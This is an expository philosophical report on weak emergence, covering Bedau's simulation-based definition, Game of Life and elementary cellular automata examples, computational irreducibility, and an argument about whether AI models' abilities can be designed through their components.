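# Weak emergence and whether high-level properties can be designed through their components

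## Weak emergence and the argument from it to design

A property of a system is weakly emergent if the system's parts and their interactions fix it completely, but nobody can work it out from them except by following the system through its states one step at a time. The philosopher Mark Bedau introduced the notion in 1997 for the kinds of system that complexity science studies, such as neural networks and grids of interacting cells. Weak emergence is one form of emergence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains as dependence combined with autonomy. A tornado, for example, depends at every moment on the dust and debris that compose it, but it does not need any particular speck, and a person can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics.

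The parts of a system determine its weakly emergent properties, so whoever controls the parts would seem to control those properties too. Applied to AI models, this reasoning leads to the view that people can bring about a model's abilities by design, and that "spontaneous" is the wrong word for them. Whether the reasoning holds depends on several terms that are easy to confuse.

### Components, levels and the micro-rule

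A traffic jam can form on a busy motorway without an accident or roadworks. The cars, with their drivers, are the components, the parts of the system at the lower level under discussion. Each component's state is its position and speed. Each driver follows roughly the same rule, speeding up when the gap ahead is long and braking when it is short. This is a micro-rule, a rule that gives a component's next state from its own present state and the states of the components it interacts with.

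Now one driver brakes slightly too late and too hard. The driver behind brakes harder still, and further back a car stops. Cars at the front of the queue pull away while new ones arrive at the back, so the jam creeps backwards although every driver in it is trying to go forwards.

The jam is a high-level property of the traffic. Such a property belongs to the system as a whole and consists in the states and arrangement of its components. The jam is only cars close together at low speed, but no single car can be a jam, and after a while the jam may contain none of the cars it started with.

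"High" and "low" are relative here. A car is a component of traffic, and it is also a system with components such as an engine and brakes. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* gives a biological example, in which a cell is the higher level for someone who studies its molecules and the lower level for someone who studies the organism. A layered system is one that people can describe at several levels, with the units of each level built from those of the level below.

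Bedau adds that under the micro-rules a component's next state depends on its neighbours, so knowing how it behaves alone is not enough to know how it will behave among others. For example, watching someone drive on an empty road does not show how they will stop and start in heavy traffic.

### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

Bedau sorts emergent properties into three kinds, the broadest of which is nominal emergence. A property is nominally emergent if the whole can have it but its components are not the kind of thing that could. For example, a cup of water is fluid and transparent, but a single water molecule cannot be either.

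Nominal emergence covers many properties, including some that are not puzzling. Bedau's example is a circle. The points that make it up have no shape, so being a circle is nominally emergent. But anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a given point can conclude at once that the figure is a circle. Philosophers call a property resultant when it follows this easily from the components. Only the two narrower kinds of emergence exclude resultant properties.

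A high-level property is weakly emergent when it is fixed by the components and the rule they follow, called the micro-rule, but can be derived from them only by simulation. The standard illustrations come from cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one simple rule. In the best known, the Game of Life, every cell is on or off. The entire micro-rule is that a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are, and every other cell is off at the next step. For many starting patterns, the only known way to find out what the grid will look like after ten thousand steps is to apply the rule ten thousand times.

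Strong emergence, the most demanding kind, requires a property to have causal powers that do not follow from those of its components, even in principle. The usual candidate is consciousness. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) considers it the only clear case, though his test is whether anyone could deduce the property from the physical facts, not whether it has new powers. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red.

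Others doubt that strong emergence occurs at all. Bedau finds no evidence that it plays a role in contemporary science. Carroll and Parola (2024) argue in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that if consciousness were strongly emergent, present physics would have to be wrong about how electrons behave inside a brain. They find that conceivable but hard to imagine. The inference to design does not depend on this dispute, because it starts from weak emergence alone, and on Bedau's definitions no property is both weakly and strongly emergent.

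### Two other senses of "weak emergence"

The term has other uses, and two of them are common enough to cause trouble.

Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when the truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. His example is the glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life that travels across the grid. Nobody who had only read the rule would expect gliders, though they follow from it. A strongly emergent property is probably also weakly emergent by this definition, because it too is unexpected. The definition also ties emergence to an observer, which Carroll and Parola object to because what counts as unexpected seems to them a matter of individual judgement.

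The glider illustrates the difference. Every four steps, a lone glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal. The glider passes Chalmers's test because its existence is surprising, but its position would fail Bedau's, because anyone who has worked through those four steps can use arithmetic to find its position after a million.

*Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson 2024) defines weak emergence in terms of causal powers, meaning only what a feature enables its owner to bring about. A feature is weakly emergent if it depends on a base feature present at the same time and has some, but not all, of that base feature's powers. In one of Wilson's examples, a person's thirst and the brain state underlying it can both lead the person to reach for a drink. If the brain state had been slightly different, the person would still have been thirsty and still have reached. The thirst leaves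 out the details of the brain state that made no difference to the reaching, because it has only some of the brain state's powers and no new ones. A strongly emergent feature, for Wilson, has at least one power that its base lacks.

She does not think Bedau's criterion is sufficient for weak emergence in her sense, because someone could accept that a system's behaviour is impossible to derive without simulation and still hold that the whole is identical with its parts. She allows that gliders may be weakly emergent for a different reason, which is that describing them takes fewer independent variables than describing their cells.

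From here on, this report uses "weak emergence" in Bedau's sense, because the inference to design is about what a person can work out from the components and then do with the result. Surprise and the number of causal powers have little bearing on that.

### Designable, designed and spontaneous

The word "design" also needs a careful definition. A setting is a particular choice of the things about the components that someone could vary: their number, their arrangement, their starting states, and the micro-rule itself if it can be changed.

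A property is *designable* if someone could specify it in advance and then, with feasible effort, choose settings that reliably yield it. Finding the settings by luck does not make a property designable, nor does a search that would take too long to complete. A property is *designed* if someone did specify it in advance and chose settings to obtain it. A property is *spontaneous* if it appears without anyone having specified it as a target. Spontaneous properties still have causes, as the motorway jam does in the way drivers accelerate and brake.

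*Thoughts on emergence* (Chalmers 1990), a post to an online discussion group, describes a computer system that becomes overloaded once about 35 people are using it. The limit results from many decisions its engineers made, but they did not design the system to have a limit of 35. In the terms above, the limit is spontaneous, though it may well be designable too, if an engineer who wanted that limit could have chosen the memory and software to produce it. Chalmers suggests that one thing people mean by "emergence" in general is that a system built on certain principles turns out to have interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it describes a relation between a property and the designer's intentions, whereas weak emergence is a relation between a property and its components.

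A farmer who wants cows that give more milk records the yields, breeds from the best animals and selects again among their offspring. Over the generations, the average yield rises. This higher yield is designed, because the farmer specified the trait in advance and chose which animals mated to obtain it.

Nobody specified the mechanism that produces the extra milk, which is some combination of genes, hormones and udder tissue. Farmers were breeding for milk long before anyone had heard of genes. They selected for the trait and got whatever mechanism the chosen animals happened to carry. If the herd also becomes less fertile, that change is spontaneous because no farmer intended it, even though it resulted from the same deliberate breeding. The answer to "Was it designed?" can therefore differ for the trait, the mechanism and the side effect.

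Chalmers makes a similar point about natural selection, which has no breeder and only the goals people read into it. Intelligence looks like an unplanned extra if they take the goal to be copying genes, but it is the goal itself if they take the goal to be producing organisms of a certain kind, such as strong, fast or intelligent ones. A real breeder has a goal of their own, which we can learn by asking.

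### The design argument

The inference from weak emergence to design has four premises:

1. The components and their rules fix the high-level property.
2. So, for any given setting, someone can compute whether the property is present.
3. So someone can find a setting that yields a wanted property.
4. The abilities of AI models are weakly emergent.

The conclusion is that those abilities are designable, and that it is a mistake to call them spontaneous.

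Premise 1 restates half of the definition of weak emergence. In the systems Bedau describes, the micro-rule and the states of all the components, together with any outside inputs and chance events, determine what the whole will do. Carroll and Parola distinguish weak emergence by the same condition, that the lower-level dynamics completely determine the higher-level dynamics.

Premise 2 turns this determination into a procedure. Carroll and Parola say it requires the theory of the components, their states, and a map from those states to the higher-level description. Someone with all three could run the lower-level theory on a computer and read off the behaviour of the whole. For the motorway, these would be a model of how drivers react, the position and speed of every car, and a criterion for when slow cars amount to a jam, such as ten in a row below walking pace.

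Premise 3 starts with a wanted property and asks for a setting that produces it, whereas the earlier steps started with a setting and asked which property it has. The reasoning is that someone who can test any setting can keep testing until one passes. For example, a road authority that wanted to get rid of the jam could try one speed limit after another in the simulator until it found one under which traffic flows.

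Premise 4 brings in AI. A language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. Its components are simple. As Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, describes it, each artificial neuron adds up its inputs, giving each a certain weight, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights. An ability of the finished model is spread across them and belongs to no single neuron, and Havlík sees no analytical route from the behaviour of the neurons to the abilities of the whole. He suggests that Bedau's notion might carry over, with one change of wording: to find out what a network will be able to do, people have to bring the ability about by training the network, so he prefers "realisation" to "simulation". He offers this as a hypothesis. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer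 from a research centre at Georgetown University, is less tentative and holds that deep learning inherently involves emergence, because the internal properties of a network are so hard to predict from its individual parameters. (AI researchers also speak of "emergent abilities" in a different sense, for abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack.)

The conclusion makes one claim about what people could do and another about how to describe what has already happened. Havlík, who comes closest to asserting premise 4, takes the opposite view on the second. He says that building neural networks was a deliberate effort, but he describes the advanced abilities of recent ones as emerging spontaneously, without explicit training on the relevant tasks. He also reports that researchers commonly see such behaviours as "discovered, not designed".

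*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) draws a related contrast between language models and the pocket calculator, whose arithmetic functions people engineered method by method. Most people would call the calculator's arithmetic designed but would hesitate to say the same of a language model's. Someone who accepts the design argument would reply that an engineer could have produced either on purpose, and that the only difference is that the language model takes more work.

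## Bedau's definition of weak emergence as derivability only by simulation

Bedau's definition of weak emergence includes premise 1 of the design argument, so anyone who grants that a property is weakly emergent also grants that premise for that property. The rest of the definition requires that the property be derivable only by simulation. This requirement needs more explanation and has drawn most of the criticism.

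### The definition, clause by clause

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) begins with a system made of parts, which may come and go, as cars join and leave a motorway. Each part has its own state, called a microstate. The system's high-level properties are "structural" macrostates, so called because they consist entirely of microstates. The interesting ones usually average over many microstates and so leave out detail. For example, the macrostate "the traffic is crawling" can hold whether a particular car is doing 8 or 11 kilometres an hour.

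Besides the micro-rule, the definition refers to external conditions, which are anything outside the system that affects the microstates. If nothing enters or leaves the system and the micro-rule is deterministic, the only external condition is the system's initial state. On a motorway with slip roads, the external conditions also include which cars arrive and when. Bedau counts chance events as external conditions too. This sounds odd, since a chance event can happen inside the system, but it lets him say that even the course of a dice game follows from the game's rules and a list of the rolls.

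To simulate the system, a person or a computer applies the micro-rule to the starting state, adds any outside input, records the new state and applies the rule again. Since a macrostate consists of microstates, they can check at every step whether it is present. A macrostate is weakly emergent if it can be derived by simulation and in no other way. The work of deriving it then grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead the derivation reaches.

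In 2002 Bedau restated the definition more compactly. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from all of the system's "micro facts", but only by simulation. The micro facts are the micro-rule, the states and positions of all the components, and the same arrivals, departures and chance events as before. He also required the property to be nominally emergent. He called the alternative to simulation a short-cut derivation, which reaches a later state without going through the states in between. For example, a formula gives the height of a stone dropped from a tower after three seconds without requiring its height after one or two.

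Bedau uses "simulation" to mean any process that repeatedly adds up the local interactions among components, whether or not it runs on a computer. Real traffic does this, so a real jam can be weakly emergent even if nobody models it.

### A claim about derivations, not about knowledge

For Bedau, whether a property is weakly emergent depends on whether a short-cut derivation exists, not on whether anyone is clever enough to find it. Such a derivation can exist before anyone discovers it, just as a mathematical proof can. If someone discovered an exact formula for traffic jams tomorrow, it would show that jams had never been weakly emergent.

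Bedau imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator". The name recalls Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could compute the whole future from the present state of every particle. The supercalculator never makes a mistake and works far faster than any human. Its answers might seem to us to arrive at once, but for a weakly emergent property it would still have to go through every step. Whether a property is weakly emergent therefore doesn't depend on how fast the computer is.

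Wilson objects that derivability still concerns what someone can find out, so it cannot show that anything in the world itself is distinctive. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, replies with a comparison to irrational numbers. Mathematicians define these as numbers that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers, but the definition describes the numbers rather than anyone's skill at writing ratios. Berenstain argues that when a limit holds for every possible reasoner, the explanation probably lies in what they are reasoning about. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, likewise holds that weak emergence reflects a complicated pattern of causes that exists whether or not anyone studies it.

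The comparison is good, but mathematicians have proved that particular numbers are irrational, and the Game of Life shows that it is much harder to prove that a particular property has no short-cut derivation.

### The Game of Life by hand

In the Game of Life, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. The table starts with three cells on in a vertical line and every other cell off. For each cell in and around the line, it gives the present state, the number of neighbours that are on, and the next state.

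| | Left of the line | On the line | Right of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above | off, 1 → off | off, 1 → off | off, 1 → off |
| Top cell | off, 2 → off | on, 1 → off | off, 2 → off |
| Centre cell | off, 3 → on | on, 2 → on | off, 3 → on |
| Bottom cell | off, 2 → off | on, 1 → off | off, 2 → off |
| Just below | off, 1 → off | off, 1 → off | off, 1 → off |

Cells further away have no neighbours that are on, so they stay off. After one step, the three on cells form a horizontal line. We can work out the next step without counting neighbours again, because the rule treats rows and columns alike. The two ends turn off, the cells above and below the centre turn on, and the line is vertical again.

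This pattern is a "blinker". It is vertical after any even number of steps and horizontal after any odd number, so it is vertical after a million steps. Because this short-cut derivation exists, the blinker's orientation at a given time is not weakly emergent.

The R pentomino starts with five on cells: two in the top row, two in the row below and one at the bottom, in a shape a little like the letter R. After one step there are six on cells and after two there are seven. After 100 steps, Bedau reports, the grid contains five blocks (two-by-two squares, which never change if nothing touches them), a blinker, a glider and some unstable clusters. Fifty steps later it contains three blocks, a blinker, two gliders and more unstable clusters.

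Some patterns grow forever. A "glider gun", for instance, keeps sending out new gliders. Bedau knows of no way to find out whether the R pentomino also grows forever except to let the game run. After 1,103 steps, the pattern settles into still and blinking pieces that just fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells, while the gliders that escaped earlier travel on. Its growth therefore stops, and this fact is weakly emergent.

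"Only by simulation" is best read as "not without simulation", because working out what happens to the R pentomino also takes reasoning. Nobody can run the game for ever to make sure that nothing else happens, so at step 1,103 a person has to look at the remaining pieces and reason, as with the blinker, that each will stand still, repeat or move away. Nobody could have reasoned this way at the start, because without the simulation they would not have known which pieces would remain.

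### Grids that have short-cuts

Bedau compares the Game of Life with two grids with simpler micro-rules. In All Life, every cell is on at the next step, whatever the state of the grid. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the whole future of every pattern.

In Spreading Life, a cell that is on stays on, and a cell that is off turns on if at least one of its neighbours is on. A single on cell becomes a square that grows by one cell in every direction at each step. After *n* steps the square has (2*n* + 1)² cells, so after a thousand steps it has 4,004,001. If several cells are on at the start, a cell is on after *n* steps exactly when it is within *n* moves of one of them, counting a diagonal move as one. We can therefore tell without simulation that the R pentomino grows for ever in Spreading Life.

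Cells in Spreading Life interact with their neighbours, as cells in the Game of Life do, so interaction alone is not enough for weak emergence. The interactions must also be complicated enough that no short-cut gives their combined effect.

Even within the Game of Life, a property can be weakly emergent in one pattern and not in another. Bedau's example is the property of producing, within 100 steps, a glider that survives for at least 12 steps. We can tell without a simulation that an empty grid lacks this property and that a grid with a single glider has it, but for a random scatter of cells we usually have to run the simulation to find out. In one of his random examples a glider is emerging by step 26, and in another none has appeared by step 115. A claim that a property is weakly emergent should therefore specify the system and its starting state. It should also specify the level of the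 components, since Bedau allows that a property could be weakly emergent relative to one choice of components and not another.

### Degrees of weak emergence

The blinker took two steps of simulation before a short-cut became available, and the R pentomino took 1,103. This looks more like a difference of degree than of kind, and Bedau agrees that a sharp line between weakly emergent and resultant properties oversimplifies. He places properties that only a finite and feasible simulation can yield at the centre of a scale. Properties lower on the scale have a short-cut in principle, but people must simulate them in practice, perhaps because the short-cut has more steps than anyone could follow. Properties higher on the scale could be derived only by an infinite or unfeasible simulation.

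The philosopher Paul Hovda replaces the yes-or-no notion with a quantity, the amount of simulation needed to derive a fact about the system. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau calls this the most precise formal definition of amounts of weak emergence he knows of, though he does not commit to any measure.

The amount of emergence depends on which methods the derivation may use besides simulation. If it may use mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every step by showing that it carries over from each step to those that follow, two steps are enough to settle the blinker's whole future. Without induction, finding its position at step 500 might require simulating all 500 steps. A figure for the amount of emergence therefore makes sense only alongside a list of the permitted methods, though this is not a serious fault.

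For design, it is more useful to know how much simulation is needed to derive a property than whether the property is weakly emergent at all. An engineer can try many more settings when each test takes a second than when it takes a month.

### Weak emergence without proof

Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate has no short-cut derivation, and that for all he knows no such proof exists. This is awkward for a definition that depends on which derivations exist. He answers that a claim of weak emergence can have strong empirical support without a proof. The support is mainly that simulation keeps giving answers where nobody has found another method. That is reasonable evidence, but it leaves most claims of weak emergence as well-supported conjectures.

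A model by Norman Packard shows what such evidence looks like in a richer system. Simple agents move about a grid and gather resources to stay alive and reproduce. Their genes determine how they react to what they sense nearby, and children inherit these genes with occasional mutations. In the version Bedau describes, each agent also carries a gene for its own mutation rate, and nobody programmed a target for that rate. In a typical run, the rates fell until they clustered between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, while the population became better at gathering resources. When the experimenters scrambled all the behavioural genes at step 333,333, the average mutation rate rose sharply and later came back down.

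Bedau counts these movements as weakly emergent because he sees no way to derive them from the rules for individual agents except by running the model. Yet he and his colleagues expected the rates to settle roughly where they did. Populations had done best around there in earlier runs with fixed mutation rates, and the researchers had hypothesised that this was because too little mutation leaves a population stuck with its old strategies and too much destroys the good ones. "Only by simulation" therefore applies to derivations from the components, and people can still learn how the whole behaves and make predictions from that. Bedau says explicitly that such generalisations, however reliable, are not derivations in his sense, because people arrive at them by observation.

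Finding a short-cut for one of these properties would not weaken premise 1, because the components determine resultant properties too. It would only make a designer's job easier.

### Does a random state count?

Many arrangements of on and off cells look like the static on an old television. Bedau's definition counts such an arrangement as weakly emergent if it can be derived only by simulation. Berenstain thinks this is too broad, because static shows no self-organisation and needs no explanation.

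Berenstain proposes keeping Bedau's condition and adding that the macrostate must be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell's state. A chessboard pattern is highly compressible because "alternate the colours" describes all of it. A grid with a few dozen black cells among many white ones is also compressible, but less so. The requirement is deliberately easy to meet, and only completely random states are supposed to fail it.

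The extra condition may be easier to meet than Berenstain intends. It relies on the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's measure of complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes an object. A short program can produce any state that the R pentomino passes through in its 1,103 steps by setting up the five cells and applying the rule the right number of times. All of these states therefore count as compressible, however disorderly they look. In a system with a simple rule and no chance events, the extra condition mainly excludes states that came from a random start.

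The design argument depends little on the answer, because designers work from a specification and nobody specifies random noise.

### Does the word explain anything?

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, complained more generally that people call intelligence or the behaviour of an ant colony emergent as if that explained it. He argued that learning that intelligence is emergent does not help anyone predict anything new about it. He does not mind the phrase "arises from" when a specific model follows, as when a chemist who says that chemistry arises from interactions between atoms can also give the physics of those interactions.

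Some readers replied that calling an ant colony's behaviour emergent at least denies that a central authority directs it or that anybody planned it. In Bedau's sense, though, the later states of the Game of Life could be weakly emergent even if a person had carefully arranged the starting cells. If the word excluded planning by definition, the design argument would fail simply because of that definition.

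Yudkowsky also remarked that if superconductivity is emergent then so is its absence, which makes the label seem empty. One reader answered that an absence adds nothing new to what the parts already had. Bedau cannot give that answer, because he says the lack of gliders is weakly emergent in most patterns without them, just as their presence is in most patterns that produce them. He can point instead to All Life and Spreading Life, which contain no weak emergence. The term separates systems that have short-cuts from those that do not, so it can be applied wrongly.

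Yudkowsky is still right that calling an ability weakly emergent does not explain it. Anyone who does so is claiming that a long derivation from the components exists, but they have not given that derivation and may not even know the micro-rule.

### Whether the whole can cause anything

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim worries that if a traffic jam is nothing more than cars, the jam itself may never cause anything. Bedau sets out and answers this worry, which is known as the exclusion argument. Suppose that a jam makes a driver stop. The driver also stops because the car in front has stopped and the driver has seen its brake lights. This component-level cause is enough to produce the effect and is more fundamental than the jam, so the jam itself seems to contribute nothing. Kim also sees an air of paradox in the idea that a whole could act on the parts it needs in order to exist.

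Bedau replies that the jam's power to hold up a driver consists in the power of individual cars to block the cars behind them, so the jam and the cars are not competing causes. The causation is also not circular, because it takes time. A jam at eight o'clock can stop a driver who arrives at five past, which helps keep the jam going, but it cannot change the events that formed it.

He supports this with ordinary cases, such as a wave that demolishes a sand castle and dislodges one particular grain. He assumes nobody finds this philosophically troubling, but someone convinced by the exclusion argument might well apply it to waves too, so the examples do not settle much by themselves. His claim that the high-level cause consists of component causes is the stronger part of the reply, because a thing cannot compete with what it is made of.

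On Bedau's account, a traffic jam has no influence beyond the combined influence of its cars, so anyone who wants emergence to give wholes a power of their own has to argue for strong emergence. Bedau adds that talk of high-level causes is fully justified only where the pattern would survive many changes in the details of its components.

### The reductions behind premise 1

Bedau points out that "reduction", which people often contrast with emergence, can refer to what a thing consists of, what causes it, or what explains it. Weakly emergent properties are reducible in the first sense because they consist only of components in a certain arrangement, and in the second because everything they do is something the components do together. The Game of Life is exactly like All Life in both respects.

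Weakly emergent properties do not reduce to the components in explanation, or at least not in the way scientists usually want. One sentence explains why every cell in All Life is on, but for the R pentomino, the explanation from the components is a record of what every relevant cell did over 1,103 steps. Bedau concedes that such derivations can be too detailed for anyone to survey and can hide simpler high-level explanations.

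Premise 1 needs only the reductions in being and causation. If two runs of a system have the same micro-rule, starting state and external conditions, they cannot differ in any weakly emergent property. External conditions must be included because a designer may not control them. A road authority, for example, can set the speed limit but not when people leave home or how alert they are. Bedau accepts that for systems that are open or involve chance, people could have all the necessary knowledge only "in principle". When the conditions stay the same, a designer can rely on a setting that has worked before to work again, even without a short explanation of why it does.

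## Predicting a system without simulating every step

Premise 2 of the design argument is that someone can compute, for any setting, whether a property is present. If the property is weakly emergent, anyone who starts from the components has to run the system to find out. Running it takes time and, for some questions, never gives an answer. How much these limits matter depends on how precise the answer has to be.

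### A rule with a short cut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its later states with substantially less work than running the system itself. Much of his evidence comes from elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a micro-rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

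The table shows what two of these rules do to a single black cell in a white row, with 1 for black and 0 for white.

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Odd numbers in Pascal's triangle follow the same pattern, because each number is the sum of the two above it, and a sum of two numbers is odd when exactly one of them is odd. Row 4 of the triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. If we replace each odd number with a black cell and each even number with a white one, then put a white cell between neighbours, we get row 4 of rule 90.

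Each number in Pascal's triangle is a binomial coefficient, C(*t*, *m*), the number of ways to choose *m* things from *t*. In rule 90, a cell *n* places to the right of the centre is black at step *t* if *t* + *n* is even and C(*t*, (*t* + *n*)/2) is odd. *Generalized linear cellular automata in groups and difference Galois theory II* (2026) gives this formula for a version of the rule whose cells hold ordinary numbers, with odd numbers then turned into black cells and even numbers into white ones.

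Lucas' theorem makes it unnecessary to calculate the enormous binomial coefficients. It states that C(*t*, *m*) is odd exactly when *t* has a 1 in every binary place where *m* has one. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) applies the theorem to a related rule. For the cell 48,576 places to the right of the centre at step 1,000,000, *m* is half of 1,000,000 + 48,576, which is 524,288, or 2¹⁹. A million has a 1 in that binary place, so the cell is black. *Automatic n-dimensional recurrences over finite p-groups with negative predecessor coordinates* (2026) describes a machine with two internal states that determines whether any entry of the triangle is odd or even by reading the binary digits of its row and column numbers.

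*Cellular automata that generate symmetrical patterns give singular functions* (2022) explains that the number of black cells in a row is 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of the step number. A million has seven 1s in binary, so row 1,000,000 has 128 black cells.

The short cut works for any starting row, including those with more than one black cell. Rule 90 is additive, which means that when we start with several black cells, a cell is black if it would be black in an odd number of the separate patterns those cells produce on their own. To find a cell's colour at step 1,000,000, we therefore need to look at only 128 of the starting cells.

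After numerical experiments, Wolfram suggested that most rules with complicated or random-looking behaviour are irreducible. However, a rule's appearance does not reliably indicate whether it is irreducible. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives rule 90 as an example of the random-looking rules that Wolfram thought nobody could predict without simulation.

### A rule with no known short cut

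Under rule 30, a cell with a white left neighbour becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black. A cell with a black left neighbour becomes black only if it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from a single black cell, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and no one has found a pattern in it.

Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the center column of Rule 30. One is whether finding the column's *n*th cell always takes at least on the order of *n* operations. Simulating every step takes about *n*² cell updates, or about a trillion for the millionth cell.

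As of September 2026 the question was still open. If the column eventually repeated, there would be a short cut, as there is for the blinker in the Game of Life. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column never becomes permanently one colour, but a longer repeating cycle remains possible. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some simple short cuts. A machine like the one for Pascal's triangle, reading the step number's binary digits from the smallest upwards, would need at least 8,191 internal states to produce the whole column. Other kinds of short cut might still exist.

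Rule 22 is a reason to be cautious about calling a system irreducible. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one cell among itself and its two neighbors is black. The rule is not additive, but *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives an exact formula for its growth from a single black cell. A long search that finds no shortcut is evidence that a system is irreducible, but not proof.

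### Why one finite case cannot be irreducible

Nobody knows the colour of the centre cell of rule 30 at step 10¹⁰⁰, and nobody could run the rule that far. Yet the cell is either black or white, so one of two very short programs, "print black" or "print white", gives the right answer at once, though we don't know which.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that the fastest program for any finite result just prints it. So the claim that no fast method exists makes sense only for a family of cases, where one program has to take any step number *n* and return the state at step *n*.

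Zwirn and Delahaye's definition also requires any efficient program to follow approximately the same path as the system, meaning that a brief computation turns each of the program's intermediate results into the corresponding state of the system. They allow an approximate match because a program can avoid the actual rows of rule 30 without taking a short cut. For example, it could run the rule with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. They prove that if a system meets their definition, no program can find its *n*th state faster than a simulation. They suggest rules 30 and 110 as candidates among the elementary rules, but leave open how fast either could be computed directly.

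Bedau's definition can still apply to a single pattern such as the R pentomino, because he asks for a derivation from the components, which writing down the answer does not provide. A designer may find a table of past results useful anyway, because it saves repeating old runs, but it does not cover settings that nobody has tried.

### Questions with no time limit

Simulating a Game of Life pattern for 10,000 steps always shows whether it has died out by then. Finding out whether it will ever die out is harder. If it does, a long enough simulation will reach the empty grid, but if it doesn't, the simulation may never show that the pattern will survive.

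Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own text, then runs for ever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". Either answer about this program would be wrong, so the algorithm cannot exist. A question that no single algorithm can settle in every case is called undecidable.

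The result also applies to Life because people have found patterns that work as universal computers, which can run any program. Gliders can carry their signals. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, note that for universal automata, determining whether a starting state will ever die down is equivalent to determining whether a program will stop. An algorithm that predicted the fate of every starting pattern in Life could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed no algorithm can do.

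Premise 2 has an exception. If the wanted property is "never dies out", then for some settings no general procedure can determine whether it is present. Irreducibility alone does not cause this, because the state at any given step can still be computed, however slowly.

The exception has limits. Undecidability rules out a single method for all patterns, but people can still settle the fate of many particular ones, such as the blinker and the R pentomino. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that different algorithms might each cover a broad group of cases. The exception also requires unlimited space. A Life grid of ten cells by ten has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so any pattern on it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat from then on. Its fate is therefore decidable in principle, though with about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states, the repetition could take longer than a human lifetime to appear. Most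 designers also need predictions only for a limited period. A road authority that wants to know whether a jam will form this year can run a simulation that stops after one simulated year.

### Predicting blocks instead of cells

Someone who doesn't need the colour of every cell may be able to predict a coarser description of the row. Replacing many component states with fewer variables in this way is called coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried it on all 256 elementary rules, using the following procedure:

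1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Give each possible block a coarse colour, with at least two different blocks sharing one.
3. Take every possible set of three neighbouring blocks and run the original rule for *N* steps to find what the middle block becomes.
4. Check that whenever two sets have the same three coarse colours, their middle blocks end up with the same coarse colour.

If the check succeeds, the coarse colours follow a micro-rule of their own, and one step of it covers *N* steps of the original. If it fails, a researcher can try another colouring or block size. The match must be exact.

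Rule 146, for example, produces a complicated, seemingly random pattern, and *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) describes the rule as possibly irreducible. A cell becomes black only when it and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111. The row can be divided into blocks of three cells, where a block counts as black if all three of its cells are black and as white otherwise. The table shows how three black blocks with white cells on either side change over time.

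| Step | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Block E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 001 | 111 | 100 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 010 | 111 | 010 | 101 |

After three steps only block C is still black. This suggests a coarse rule in which a block stays black if it and both its neighbours are black, and is otherwise white. This is rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256.

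Working backwards shows that it always holds. If three neighbouring cells have just become black, the five cells above them must all have been black. The first three of those five cannot be 001, because the next overlapping three would have to begin 01, and none of the three cases does. They cannot be 100 either, because the next three would have to be 001, and the three after that would begin 01. That leaves 111, which forces the other two cells to be black as well. By the same reasoning, the step before that had seven black cells in a row, and the one before that had nine. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start.

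We can now predict, without simulating rule 146, when a run of 999 black blocks with white cells on both sides will disappear. The run loses one block from each end every three steps, so the last block is gone after 1,500 steps. The coarse rule omits all the finer detail in the surrounding cells.

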